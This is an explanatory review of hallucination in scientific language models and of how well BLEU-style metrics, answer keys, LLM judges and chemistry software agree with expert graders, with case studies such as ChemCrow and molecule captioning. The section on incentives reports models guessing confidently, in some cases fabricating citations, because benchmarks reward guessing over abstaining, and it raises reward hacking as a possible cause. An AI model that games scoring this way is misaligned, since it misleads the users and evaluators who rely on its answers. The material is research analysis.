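# Hallucination in scientific language models and whether automated evaluation catches what experts would

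## Scientific hallucination and the ways it is checked

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and can use this to answer questions, summarise papers or propose experiments. Chemists, physicists, biologists and physicians now use these models in their work. The models write fluently about almost anything, but some of what they write is false. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. A related problem is the misleading output, which gives a wrong picture even when every sentence in it is true.

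The obvious way to find either is to have a domain expert, someone with research-level training in the relevant subfield, read the output. Experts are few and slow, and one test of a model can produce thousands of answers, so developers and researchers rely mostly on automated evaluation, which scores outputs without a person reading each one. How often its results match the expert's depends on the kind of mistake and on what the output is compared with.

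### Four kinds of failure

The simplest failure is an invented fact or source. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" In genomics, it stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, a piece of software. One chatbot answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another an investment fund, and the third "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and none answered "I don't know".

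A model can also start from true facts and draw a wrong conclusion. For example, it might conclude that carbon dioxide is a polar molecule because both of its bonds are polar, meaning that the electrons sit closer to the oxygen atoms. The molecule is nonpolar because it is straight and the two pulls cancel. Someone who checked only the premise would miss the error.

Overstatement is harder to identify. Suppose a drug lowered blood pressure over eight weeks in a trial of sixty middle-aged men, and a model summarises the trial as "the drug lowers blood pressure". The summary leaves out who the patients were, how few there were and how long the trial lasted, so it makes a broader claim that may be true but that the trial does not show.

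Finally, a correct answer can rest on faulty reasoning. For example, one can derive the radius of a non-rotating black hole by setting the kinetic energy of a particle moving at the speed of light, ½mc², equal to GMm/r, the energy it needs to escape from a mass M. The result, r = 2GM/c², is correct, but the derivation is wrong because this formula for kinetic energy does not hold at the speed of light and Newton's theory of gravity does not hold near a black hole. A student who uses the same method on another problem will probably get it wrong.

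### A disputed word

Researchers disagree about which of these failures to call "hallucination". Early work on text generation used the term only for output that was unfaithful to a source document. Later writers extended it to false claims about the world, then to conflicts with instructions or logic. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, include anything factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without reliable grounding. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to limit the term to confident incorrectness. In their view, a model that replies "I am not sure, but maybe 80 °C" has not hallucinated, even if the figure is wrong, because the reader has a warning.

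Kim and colleagues also reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They then surveyed 24 of the first authors. All but one said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

A tool built on a loose definition of hallucination may detect the wrong thing. Kim and colleagues sorted the wrong answers of two small open models by asking each question again in many wordings. If any rewording produced the correct answer, they called the error a "semantic illusion", meaning that the model had the knowledge but misapplied it. If the model never answered correctly but admitted uncertainty at some point, they classified the question as expressed uncertainty. They called the remaining errors, which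 were confident under every wording, "confabulations".

Of the 14 published detection methods tested, seven estimate how uncertain the model is, and a higher score means a hallucination is more likely. The average score was 0.61 for expressed uncertainty, 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions, roughly the reverse of the desired order. When the instructions invited the models to say "I don't know", the detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations. Scores varied considerably between detectors, and the questions were general trivia, so the exact figures can't be assumed to hold for chemistry or medicine. Even so, a detector can perform respectably overall by flagging replies that already carry a warning.

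A definition of hallucination based on what a model presents as fact is the stricter kind. It is broader in one respect, because it also counts unsupported statements that are true.

### Why models produce false statements

A leading explanation of hallucination has two parts, one about statistics and one about incentives. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) begin with pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that the model would generate errors even if this text contained none.

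The proof compares writing true statements with the seemingly easier task of recognising them. Take all plausible statements and divide them into a valid set V and an error set E. Now use the model as a sorter: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and label it an error otherwise. Try the sorter on a mixture, half of it valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half of it errors picked at random. The theorem is then

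error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (error rate of the sorter) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text. The factor of 2 is easiest to see for a false statement that the sorter accepts. That statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test mixture, but the model itself generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, at least twice as often. The two corrections are small in the cases of interest. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, and the usual training objective pushes δ towards zero.

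A model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will write false ones. This is a minor problem for spelling and grammar, which have patterns the model can learn, but arbitrary facts such as birthdays have no pattern. For these facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. A melting point reported in only one paper seems to be a similar case.

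Kalai and colleagues acknowledge limits to their argument. Most publications appear in many places, so the bound gives no reason to expect invented references, yet these are a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the way the model stores such information may be the cause. The theorem also covers only pretraining, so it does not rule out a system that never hallucinates, such as a program that answers from a fixed list of facts and otherwise replies "I don't know".

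Why, then, do models not learn to say "I don't know" in the later stages of training? Here the explanation turns to tests. Consider a model that is 30% sure of its answer to a chemistry question. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". The expected scores are

- guess: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3
- "I don't know": 0

If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a model with a 30% chance of being right should guess, and so should one with a 1% chance. If each wrong answer instead loses three points, the expected score of the 30% guess falls to 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, and "I don't know" is the better reply. A penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t, so a three-point penalty corresponds to t = 0.75. Kalai and colleagues propose stating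 this rule in the question itself.

They looked at ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply earns 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations earns 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" could well score lower than a reply containing hallucinations.

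Kalai and colleagues tested two 2025 OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini is therefore the better model by accuracy, but GPT-5-mini ranks higher if each correct answer earns one point and each error loses one. Under that rule, o4-mini scores −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8.

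The main objection to better incentives is that they cannot help a model that cannot tell which of its answers are correct. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, conjecture that models may be unable to separate their correct answers from their errors perfectly. If so, every rule that makes a model abstain more will also suppress correct answers. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) goes further and attributes the problem to the architecture, arguing that models of the current type learn "I do not know" only as a phrase, with no corresponding internal state.

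The stronger version is hard to reconcile with the SimpleQA results. When told never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. When left to decide for itself whether to abstain, it lost about a quarter of those correct answers and avoided nearly three quarters of the errors. Abstaining at random would have reduced both by the same proportion. Yona and colleagues' conjecture is still fairly consistent with these results, since a quarter of the correct answers is a considerable loss.

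Models also may not follow a stated rule about when to abstain. Four frontier models in the 2026 study abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of three and nine points they would still have done better by never answering. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested smaller open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%, but with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

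No one has directly shown that reward causes hallucination. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, found far more invented citations after the later stages of training than before them, but concludes that instruction-following alone could account for the rise. The incentive argument shows that most tests reward guessing, but how much of the hallucination in current models comes from that reward is an open question.

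### Four families of automated evaluation

A text-overlap metric compares the words of an output with the words of a reference text. BLEU measures how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE mostly measures how much of the reference appears in the output, and METEOR adds credit for synonyms and for different endings of the same word. None of these metrics measures whether the output is true. For example, if the reference is "The drug inhibits the enzyme at low concentrations" and the output is "The drug activates the enzyme at low concentrations", seven of the eight words match even though the meaning is reversed. "Small doses block the enzyme" is a fair paraphrase but shares only two words with the reference. Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, judge that BLEU and ROUGE fail to capture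 factual consistency. This is a particular problem for molecules, because changing one syllable of a name can make it refer to a different compound.

Grading against an answer key avoids the problem of style because only the final answer counts. The key is the full set of reference answers, which are the answers a test treats as correct. A rule-based grader compares the model's final answer with the key, checking for the same letter, the same string of characters, or a number within some tolerance. It does not check the working, so the faulty black-hole derivation would get full marks. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a survey, criticises tests that score only outcomes for the same reason. The grader also cannot detect a mistake in the key, or recognise a correct answer in a form its rules do not cover, such as 3/2 where the key has 1.5.

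That last weakness can be large. On 240 randomly chosen replies to short factual questions, a fixed-rule grader agreed with Moon's adjudicated labels 83.8% of the time, while a language-model grader agreed 97.1% of the time.

Results like this explain the appeal of the language-model judge, a language model that grades, compares or finds errors in another model's output. The judge may compare the output with a reference answer, a rival output, or a rubric, which is a written list of the points for which an answer earns credit. Moon's grader had the reference answer and only needed to decide whether two short answers matched. Some judges have a very different job, because they have nothing to compare the output with and must rely on their own training. Such a judge may accept an invented melting point that was plausible enough for another model to write. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning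 Lifecycle* warns that when the judge and the model it grades come from the same family, their agreement may reflect a shared mistake. Judges can also err when they have a reference, and Kalai and colleagues point to mathematics tests in which judges sometimes passed long answers that were wrong.

In a computed check, software with fixed rules, such as a chemistry toolkit, compares some property of the output with a rule, a calculated value or a stored record. Many of the checks in chemistry work on SMILES, a notation for writing a molecule's structure as a line of text. Ethanol, for example, is written CCO, which represents two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom in a chain, with the hydrogen atoms left out.

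Software can consistently check whether a SMILES string describes a possible molecule and calculate its weight, but it misses errors that its rules don't cover. Suppose a chemist asks for ethanol and the model returns COC, which is dimethyl ether, a flammable gas. The molecule is valid and has the same atoms and weight as ethanol, so only a comparison with ethanol's structure would expose the error. Similarly, finding a paper in a database proves that the paper exists, but not that it supports the sentence that cites it.

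### Measuring the checker

Measuring how good a checker is requires a set of outputs whose errors are already known, usually because experts have marked them. For example, the set might contain 200 statements from a model, 20 of which have an error.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Free of error | 36 | 144 | 180 |
| Total | 52 | 148 | 200 |

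Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real errors that the checker flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of error-free outputs that it leaves unflagged, here 144 of 180, or 80%. Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors, here only 16 of 52, or 31%. A scientist who followed up every flag would find nothing wrong in more than two thirds of cases. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* describes this pattern in a test of verifiers, where recall was high but false alarms could dominate in use.

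Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. A checker that flags 80 of 100 flawed statements and 20 of 100 sound ones has a precision of 80%. Precision measured on a test set where half the items contain planted errors is therefore a poor guide to precision where errors are rare.

Ordinary accuracy is also misleading because a checker that never flagged anything would be useless, yet it would classify 180 of the 200 statements in the table correctly, or 90%. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging sensitivity and specificity. A checker that flags nothing scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, the same as random guessing, while the checker in the table scores 0.8.

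All of these measures count a flag as correct if the flagged output contains an error anywhere. This is reasonable for a single sentence but may not be for a three-page derivation, where a checker can object to a sound step on page one when the real mistake is on page three. Localisation, which means naming the exact place where the error occurs, is a separate and stricter test.

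## ChemCrow: a language-model judge against chemists

ChemCrow is a chemistry assistant that runs on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Its developers had a panel of chemists and a language-model judge grade answers from ChemCrow and from GPT-4 alone. The chemists preferred ChemCrow, but the judge preferred GPT-4.

GPT-4 wrote confidently about chemistry but could not reliably turn a compound's systematic name into its structure, which ordinary software can do exactly. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) therefore connected GPT-4 to such software, with 18 tools in the final version. Some tools look up a molecule's SMILES string, price or hazards. Others search the literature, predict the product of a reaction, or plan a synthesis, which is a route for making a compound from simpler ones. GPT-4 writes what it needs next, names a tool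 and supplies an input. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and GPT-4 continues until it reaches a final answer.

The tools did not prevent every error. In one early example, the user asked whether it was cheaper to make or buy the cholesterol drug atorvastatin. ChemCrow added up $91 for the ingredients, found a price of $6 for the drug, and recommended buying it. The prices were real, but the comparison was meaningless because the $6 was for one milligram of the drug, while one of the ingredients came in a 250-milligram pack.

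### The two sets of grades

Bran and colleagues worked with chemists to write 14 tasks in synthesis, molecular design and chemical reasoning. ChemCrow and GPT-4 each answered them. The researchers gave GPT-4 no tools but instructed it to act as an expert chemist.

Four expert chemists then graded the answers on chemical correctness, quality of reasoning and task completion. They also said which answer they were more satisfied with. To hide which system wrote each answer, the researchers shuffled the answers and added a step that summarised ChemCrow's output, since its usual format would have identified it.

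The judge, called EvaluatorGPT, was a separate copy of GPT-4 instructed to act as a teacher marking two students. It graded each answer out of ten and commented on its strengths and weaknesses.

The chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow overall, especially on the harder tasks. GPT-4 did better only on easy ones, such as synthesising the painkiller paracetamol or the insect repellent DEET. Both compounds are well known, so GPT-4 could probably repeat a route from its training text. ChemCrow was also at a disadvantage on these tasks because it was instructed to favour its tools over what GPT-4 had learned in training. But EvaluatorGPT rated GPT-4 higher on average, mostly praising how fluent and complete the answers seemed.

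The size of the gap depends on the version of the paper. In the first version, the authors did the human grading themselves. ChemCrow led GPT-4 by nearly 4.4 points out of ten on chemical correctness and by 2.75 on task completion, while EvaluatorGPT rated the two about equal. The authors recommended that impartial chemists repeat the grading, and a later version used the panel of four. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* reports human accuracy scores of 9.24 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4. That gap matches the first version's, so the scores are probably the ChemCrow authors' own grades.

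The journal version, published under the same title (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024), also reports the reasoning result differently. The 2023 text had ChemCrow ahead on all three criteria. The 2024 results section has it ahead on accuracy and completeness but describes the two systems as similar in reasoning, which makes sense because GPT-4 does the reasoning in both.

### Takemoto's catalyst

One task was to plan a synthesis of Takemoto's catalyst, a small organic molecule that speeds up certain reactions and favours one mirror-image form of the product. GPT-4 proposed a long route that, according to the expert analysis, did not lead to the catalyst. The route used unnecessary protecting groups (temporary caps on a molecule's reactive parts), and one step risked losing the molecule's own left- or right-handedness.

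ChemCrow proposed a single step, which the chemists rated highly. Its developers also had it synthesize this catalyst on a robotic platform at IBM Research, and the robot produced the expected compound.

EvaluatorGPT gave GPT-4 the higher grade. It credited the answer with addressing handedness and protecting groups, two of the points on which the experts had faulted the plan, and wrote that the answer "demonstrates a deep understanding of organic synthesis". GPT-4 had mentioned the topics a good chemist would consider, and EvaluatorGPT seems to have rewarded this without checking whether the steps made sense.

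The chemists and EvaluatorGPT could agree on more familiar chemistry. Another task, close to a textbook question, asked how a different palladium catalyst would change the outcome of a reaction. All the graders gave both answers between 9 and 10 out of 10.

### Why did the judge prefer the worse answers?

Bran and colleagues argue that when GPT-4 doesn't understand a question well enough to answer it, it also lacks the information to evaluate the answers. They conclude that such a judge is unusable wherever factual accuracy matters and cannot yet replace experts.

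This is plausible but does not necessarily follow, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model that cannot recognise false statements will write them, but they did not prove the converse. A model that writes false statements might still recognise some of them, particularly if it can compare them with a better answer, as EvaluatorGPT could. However, EvaluatorGPT had no tools and no reference answer, so it could judge the chemistry only from what GPT-4 had learned in training.

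A preference for fluent writing is another possible cause. It could accompany ignorance, since a judge that cannot follow the chemistry has little else to go on, but a judge that knows the chemistry might also give style too much weight. The main evidence for this explanation is EvaluatorGPT's own comments, which are weak evidence because the prompt in the first version asked for the grade before the reasons, and reasons that a model writes after a grade may not be what produced it.

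Another concern is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of related models. *LEXam* (2025), a test of legal reasoning, cites two earlier studies of this bias and treats it as a major drawback of language-model judges. EvaluatorGPT was the same model as one of the contestants, GPT-4, but ChemCrow also used GPT-4 to write its answers, so the judge was related to both. GPT-4's unaided answers, however, relied only on what the model had learned about chemistry. A second copy with the same misconceptions could accept those answers as correct even without a bias towards its own prose.

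Some of the disagreement may also come from differences in what the graders were asked to assess. The chemists graded the correctness of the chemistry, whereas EvaluatorGPT was told to consider only whether the answer addressed the task and whether the overall thought process was correct. That difference can't explain the verdict on Takemoto's catalyst, though, because a route that does not lead to the requested compound fails both of EvaluatorGPT's criteria.

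Separating these causes would require changing one thing at a time, for example by giving the judge a reference answer, rewriting both answers in the same style, or using another company's model as the judge. One judge and 14 tasks are too few to do this. The journal version reports 56 human ratings for each criterion, but they come from four chemists rating the same 14 pairs of answers, so they provide much less information than ratings of 56 separate tasks would. Bran and colleagues also acknowledge that their choice of tasks may have introduced bias. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4, used in this way in 2023, could prefer a false answer to a sound one, but much weaker evidence about why.

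### Dietitians and psychologists

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, ran a larger comparison in two health fields. They wrote 25 questions on diet and 25 on mental health, and had GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer in each pair for their own field. GPT-4, as the judge, compared the same pairs twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with an "expert persona", which told it to act as a dietitian or psychologist. Ten lay people per field also took part.

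| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge with expert persona and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Judge and lay people | 80% | 80% |
| Judge with expert persona and lay people | 76% | 76% |

Random guessing would give 50%, and the experts' agreement with each other is a more realistic ceiling than 100%. On that scale, the judge with ordinary instructions got only about halfway from chance to the experts' level.

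The written explanations suggest that the judge often overlooked problems the experts noticed. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the reader what condition they probably had based on a few nonspecific symptoms. A dietitian objected that an answer for someone with diabetes did not stress the dangers of a ketogenic diet. The judge also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts often preferred short answers that a patient could follow. Like EvaluatorGPT, the judge gave its reasons only after making its choice.

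Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the judge agrees more with lay people because developers tune models largely on lay people's ratings. Their experiment does not test this directly, and lay people may agree with the judge simply because both miss the same errors. The expert persona added no knowledge of nutrition or psychology, yet it moved the judge towards the experts and away from the lay people. Part of the original gap may therefore have come from different standards rather than missing knowledge. But each shift was four percentage points, or one question in 25.

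Self-preference is a less natural explanation here than in the ChemCrow experiment, because OpenAI models wrote both answers and neither was the judge. GPT-4 may still have favoured GPT-4o because it was the more closely related model.

### Giving the judge the missing knowledge

A language-model judge can grade differently from experts even when it has the correct answer, so ignorance is not the whole problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports an example from law. Several language models took the written exam for membership of Poland's National Board of Appeal, and GPT-4o graded their work after being given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. Its marks for style and language were broadly similar to the examining committee's, but it gave much higher marks for the use of legal provisions and the flow of the argument. It also largely overlooked the legal and logical weaknesses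 that the committee had listed.

*PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, had a better result with a different method. Experts wrote detailed rubrics, and the judge only decided whether an answer met each point. The researchers measured agreement on 101 tasks with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, averaged 0.603 and 0.605 with the experts, while the experts scored 0.589 with each other. A third judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.535 with the experts.

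The two studies used different judges and subjects, so the rubric may not account for all of the difference. Still, checking whether an answer mentions a particular exception to a rule is easier than deciding how good a whole legal argument is. Experts who write a rubric have already done much of the work of deciding what a good answer needs.

The choice of judge also matters. In *MSQA* (2025), a test of graduate-level materials science, GPT-4o's verdicts matched those of human annotators about 77% of the time. The cheaper GPT-4o-mini often passed long, incorrect answers, accepted vague or irrelevant explanations, and did not consistently detect scientific errors. This suggests that weaker judges may rely more on how an answer looks, but a comparison of two models is limited evidence.

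### Later tests in chemistry

No published study appears to have repeated the ChemCrow comparison with a stronger judge. Several studies have measured how well newer judges agree with people on other chemistry tasks.

The highest agreement figures come from simple verdicts. In *ChemOrch* (2025), a language-model judge and human graders agreed in up to 99.75% of cases on yes-or-no questions about molecular properties. For general chemistry answers graded with a numerical score, the correlation was 0.796, where 1 would be perfect. Yes-or-no questions leave little room for style to influence the grade, so they are a weak test of the problem that ChemCrow exposed.

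*ChemExplain* (2026) had a much newer judge, GPT-5.2, and eight chemistry experts rate the same 600 exam questions. Agreement was very high, at 0.919 on a scale where 1 is perfect. However, they rated the quality of the questions, not the truth of a model's answers. The sample also contained only questions already accepted for the test, so there were probably few bad ones to disagree about.

The closest later test is *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on planning experiments. Two researchers with chemistry expertise and a language-model judge graded the same 60 pieces of written reasoning from language models. In the part of the test on predictive reasoning, the judge's ranking correlated with one expert's at 0.590 and with the other's at 0.723. The experts' rankings correlated with each other at 0.651, so the judge's ranking was about as close to each expert's as theirs were to each other.

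When the researchers averaged the grades for each model and compared the rankings of the models, the judge's correlations with the experts rose to 0.862 and 0.920. A judge can therefore rank models quite well and still be unreliable about a single answer, which is what matters to a chemist deciding whether to try a proposed synthesis. Correlation also doesn't measure how strict a judge is. A judge that added two points to each of the experts' grades would rank the answers exactly as they did, but would pass some that they would fail.

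## Descriptions of molecules

In molecule captioning, a language model tries to describe a molecule in words from its SMILES string. For CCO, it might write that the molecule is ethanol, an alcohol with two carbon atoms. These descriptions should be easier to check than most scientific writing, because the string specifies which atoms the molecule has and how they connect. But most tests compare the description with another description rather than with the molecule.

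The reference descriptions usually come from ChEBI-20, a set of 33,010 molecules with text from ChEBI, a database of compounds of biological interest. The text follows a house style, in which an entry typically begins "The molecule is a", names a class of compounds, and then describes what the molecule derives from and its role in living things.

### Matching the house style

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?*, tested five language models on captioning and seven other chemistry tasks. For captioning, they compared the models with MolT5-Large, a specialist model that had learned from about 26,000 ChEBI-20 descriptions. Some of the general models saw example captions before they wrote their own. These are some of the average scores on 100 molecules, where BLEU-2 counts matching words and matching pairs of neighbouring words:

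| | BLEU-2 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| MolT5-Large | 0.482 | 0.530 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.062 | 0.209 |
| GPT-4, ten random examples | 0.260 | 0.320 |
| GPT-4, ten examples of similar molecules | 0.464 | 0.519 |
| Davinci-003, ten examples of similar molecules | 0.488 | 0.478 |

MolT5 and the best version of GPT-4 perform almost equally well. However, when the researchers looked at the captions for three molecules, MolT5's contained more statements that violated chemical facts than GPT-4's, which contained only a few.

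One of the three was a single atom, magnesium-25. Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model with the best BLEU-2 score in the table, reproduced 19 of the 22 words in the reference but got the other three, the numbers, wrong. It gave the average mass of natural magnesium instead of the mass of this isotope, and the abundance and nuclear spin of magnesium-24. GPT-4 without examples correctly explained that magnesium has atomic number 12 and that this isotope therefore has 13 neutrons, but its answer did not resemble a ChEBI entry.

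The table also suggests how much of the score depends on style. Ten random examples show GPT-4 what a ChEBI entry looks like but very little about the next molecule, yet they raised its BLEU-2 score from 0.062 to 0.260. The further rise with similar molecules is harder to interpret, because those examples may contain facts that also apply to the new molecule.

Three molecules can only illustrate the problem, but later researchers have made the same complaint. *MolSight* (2026) points out that a single wrong number can make a caption completely wrong while hardly changing its BLEU or ROUGE score. It therefore also uses multiple-choice questions about each molecule's structure, source, properties and applications. However, *LatentChem* (2026), which introduced a new chemistry model, still evaluates captions with BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR.

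### One wrong word

Wu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MolErr2Fix*, collected real errors from model-written captions. One of these concerns a form of cinnamic acid with a trifluoromethyl group, a carbon atom carrying three fluorine atoms, attached to its six-carbon ring. The group is at the "para" position, but the caption put it at "meta". In simplified form:

- Reference: "The molecule is a trans-cinnamic acid with a trifluoromethyl group at the para position."
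- Output: "The molecule is a trans-cinnamic acid with a trifluoromethyl group at the meta position."

| Sequence length | Matching sequences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 13 of 14 | 93% |
| Two words | 11 of 13 | 85% |
| Three words | 10 of 12 | 83% |
| Four words | 9 of 11 | 82% |

BLEU usually combines these four shares by multiplying them and taking the fourth root, which gives 0.86 out of 1. In a longer description, one wrong word would lower the score even less.

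The chemistry is wrong because para means the group is directly opposite the rest of the molecule on the ring, while meta is one position away from there. Moving the group makes a different compound with the same atoms and weight. A chemist who ordered it would have the wrong substance, and measurements on it might not hold for the para compound.

A correct answer could be "This is (E)-4-(trifluoromethyl)cinnamic acid", where "4" means the same as "para" and "(E)" the same as "trans". Only two of its four words match the reference, and no pair of neighbouring words does. Its BLEU score is therefore zero (unless the program uses a variant that avoids zeros), compared with 0.86 for the wrong answer.

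A single letter can make a description wrong. Another caption in Wu and colleagues' collection labeled a molecule as the R form of lipoic acid, the natural form, but the SMILES string described its mirror image, the S form. The two forms may have different effects in the body.

### A lower score for much the same chemistry

A text-overlap score can also fall without any clear change in the chemistry. In *Reasoning or Just Prompting?*, Lu, Li and Bian (2026) experimented on LatentChem, a model that does part of its working in internal lists of numbers instead of words. Normally, the model put nearly its whole description in the final answer, which averaged 123 words. When the researchers blocked access to the lists, it wrote out numbered steps before giving a final answer of 17 words, though the total length hardly changed.

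METEOR scored only the final answer, and the average score fell from 0.156 to 0.061. A language-model judge, given the complete responses and facts from a chemistry toolkit, found no clear difference in correctness. When Lu and colleagues asked for a descriptive paragraph in the final answer, the model recovered more than half of the lost score.

The judge may have missed some errors, and it did not grade completeness, so one set of descriptions may have been better than the other. Still, most of the drop in METEOR seems to come from where the model put its sentences. Someone who saw only the METEOR scores would probably have concluded that the model had forgotten a lot of chemistry.

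### Scoring the scientific terms

An obvious improvement is to ignore phrases such as "The molecule is a" and score the scientific terms. Mol-Hallu, a metric from 2025, does this in four steps.

1. It uses a database of 97,219 scientific entities, which are terms with a specific scientific meaning, to find the ones that matter in a description.
2. It calculates an entailed precision, which is roughly how much of the output the known facts support. "Entailed" means that a term earns credit according to how probable it is that the facts support it, so it need not match word for word.
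3. It calculates an entailed recall, roughly how much of what the description should contain the output covers, and combines the two into an F1 score. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and it is high only when both are high.
4. It applies a weight, γ, that penalises wrong entities:

γ = 1 − (wrong entities / total entities)^0.5

If a description names four entities and one is wrong, the weight γ is 1 − √0.25 = 0.5. A proportional penalty would leave a weight of 0.75, so the square root penalizes the first few errors heavily. One wrong entity in sixteen reduces the weight to 0.75, and a description whose entities are all wrong has a weight of zero.

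Mol-Hallu gave one output 1.6 out of 100, while three of the older metrics gave it 83.8, 87.5 and 91.5. A stock sentence can easily produce such a gap. If a model writes that a molecule is a natural product found in a certain plant, and names the wrong plant, almost all the words match the reference description but the only informative part is false.

The developers also investigated why models hallucinate about molecules. The questions in their data often included both the drug's name and its structure, either of which is in principle enough to identify the molecule. Hiding the name lowered performance by about 21 points, while removing the structure lowered it by only about 5. The models seem to have relied mostly on the name, repeating what they had learned about the drug and working out little from the structure. They may therefore do well on famous drugs but badly on a new compound they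 have learned nothing about.

No one appears to have published a comparison between Mol-Hallu scores and chemists' grades, so it is unclear whether a chemist would agree with the score of 1.6 for that output. Mol-Hallu is clearly stricter than BLEU about scientific terms, but whether it ranks two imperfect descriptions as a chemist would is unknown. The formula also treats all wrong entities alike, so a wrong plant and a wrong toxicity have the same effect on γ, though a chemist would hardly consider them equally serious.

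The formula also does not penalise length itself. Three wrong entities in twelve give the same weight, γ, as one in four. A model could even raise γ by padding its answer. Adding twelve safe, correct terms to a description with one wrong entity in four raises γ from 0.5 to 0.75. But a long answer may well lose points on precision, because any true detail missing from the record of known facts looks unsupported.

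A related metric shows how large this last effect might be. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Large Molecular Language Model via Relation-aware Multimodal Collaboration*, propose CHARM, the share of entities in a description that are wrong or have no basis in the molecule. By this measure, 99.0% of the entities GPT-4o mentioned counted as hallucinated, falling to 74.0% after the researchers showed the model some example captions.

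GPT-4o is unlikely to have been wrong about 99 terms in every 100. The same examples raised its BLEU score from 1.6 to 31.1, which shows that it had started to write more like the reference, and this probably explains some of the apparent drop in hallucination. The results for o1-mini support this explanation. Examples lowered its CHARM score from 99.1% to 83.5%, but its average grade from a GPT-4o judge fell slightly, from 2.17 to 2.01 out of 5. Park and colleagues do not compare either measure with chemists' grades.

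Comparing the description with the molecule avoids this problem. *Entropy-Guided Dynamic Tokens for Graph-LLM Alignment in Molecular Understanding* (2026) checks descriptions against a vetted list of each molecule's functional groups, the clusters of atoms that largely determine how it reacts, such as the OH of an alcohol. The hallucination rate is the percentage of molecules for which a model mentions at least one group that isn't there. House style should affect this measure much less, but it covers only functional groups and counts a description with one invented group the same as one with five.

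### Can models find the errors?

If no formula can recognise every chemical error, perhaps another language model can. Wu and colleagues tested this directly. They had five models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a version of MolT5, describe ChEBI-20 molecules with fewer than 100 atoms. A doctoral student and a master's student in chemistry then marked the errors, and a chemistry professor made spot checks. The result was a set of 525 molecules and 1,193 errors of six types:

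| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional group | 26.6% | Calling a sulfo group a sulfonamide |
| Classification | 25.4% | Calling 1,4-dioxin aromatic |
| Derivation | 18.4% | Naming phosphoric acid as the parent instead of phosphorous acid |
| Composition | 12.7% | Calling a five-carbon alcohol 2-butanol, which has four |
| Stereochemistry | 9.3% | Calling S-lipoic acid the R form |
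| Position | 7.5% | Writing meta for para |

Wu and colleagues gave 14 models four tasks. In detection, the model read the SMILES string and the faulty description and listed the types of error present. In localisation, it had to quote the faulty passage. For explanation and correction, the researchers showed it the passage, so it only had to say what was wrong or rewrite it. These are selected results, all in percent:

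| | Detection (F1) | Localisation | Explanation | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 66.6 | 41.1 | 21.6 | 7.4 |
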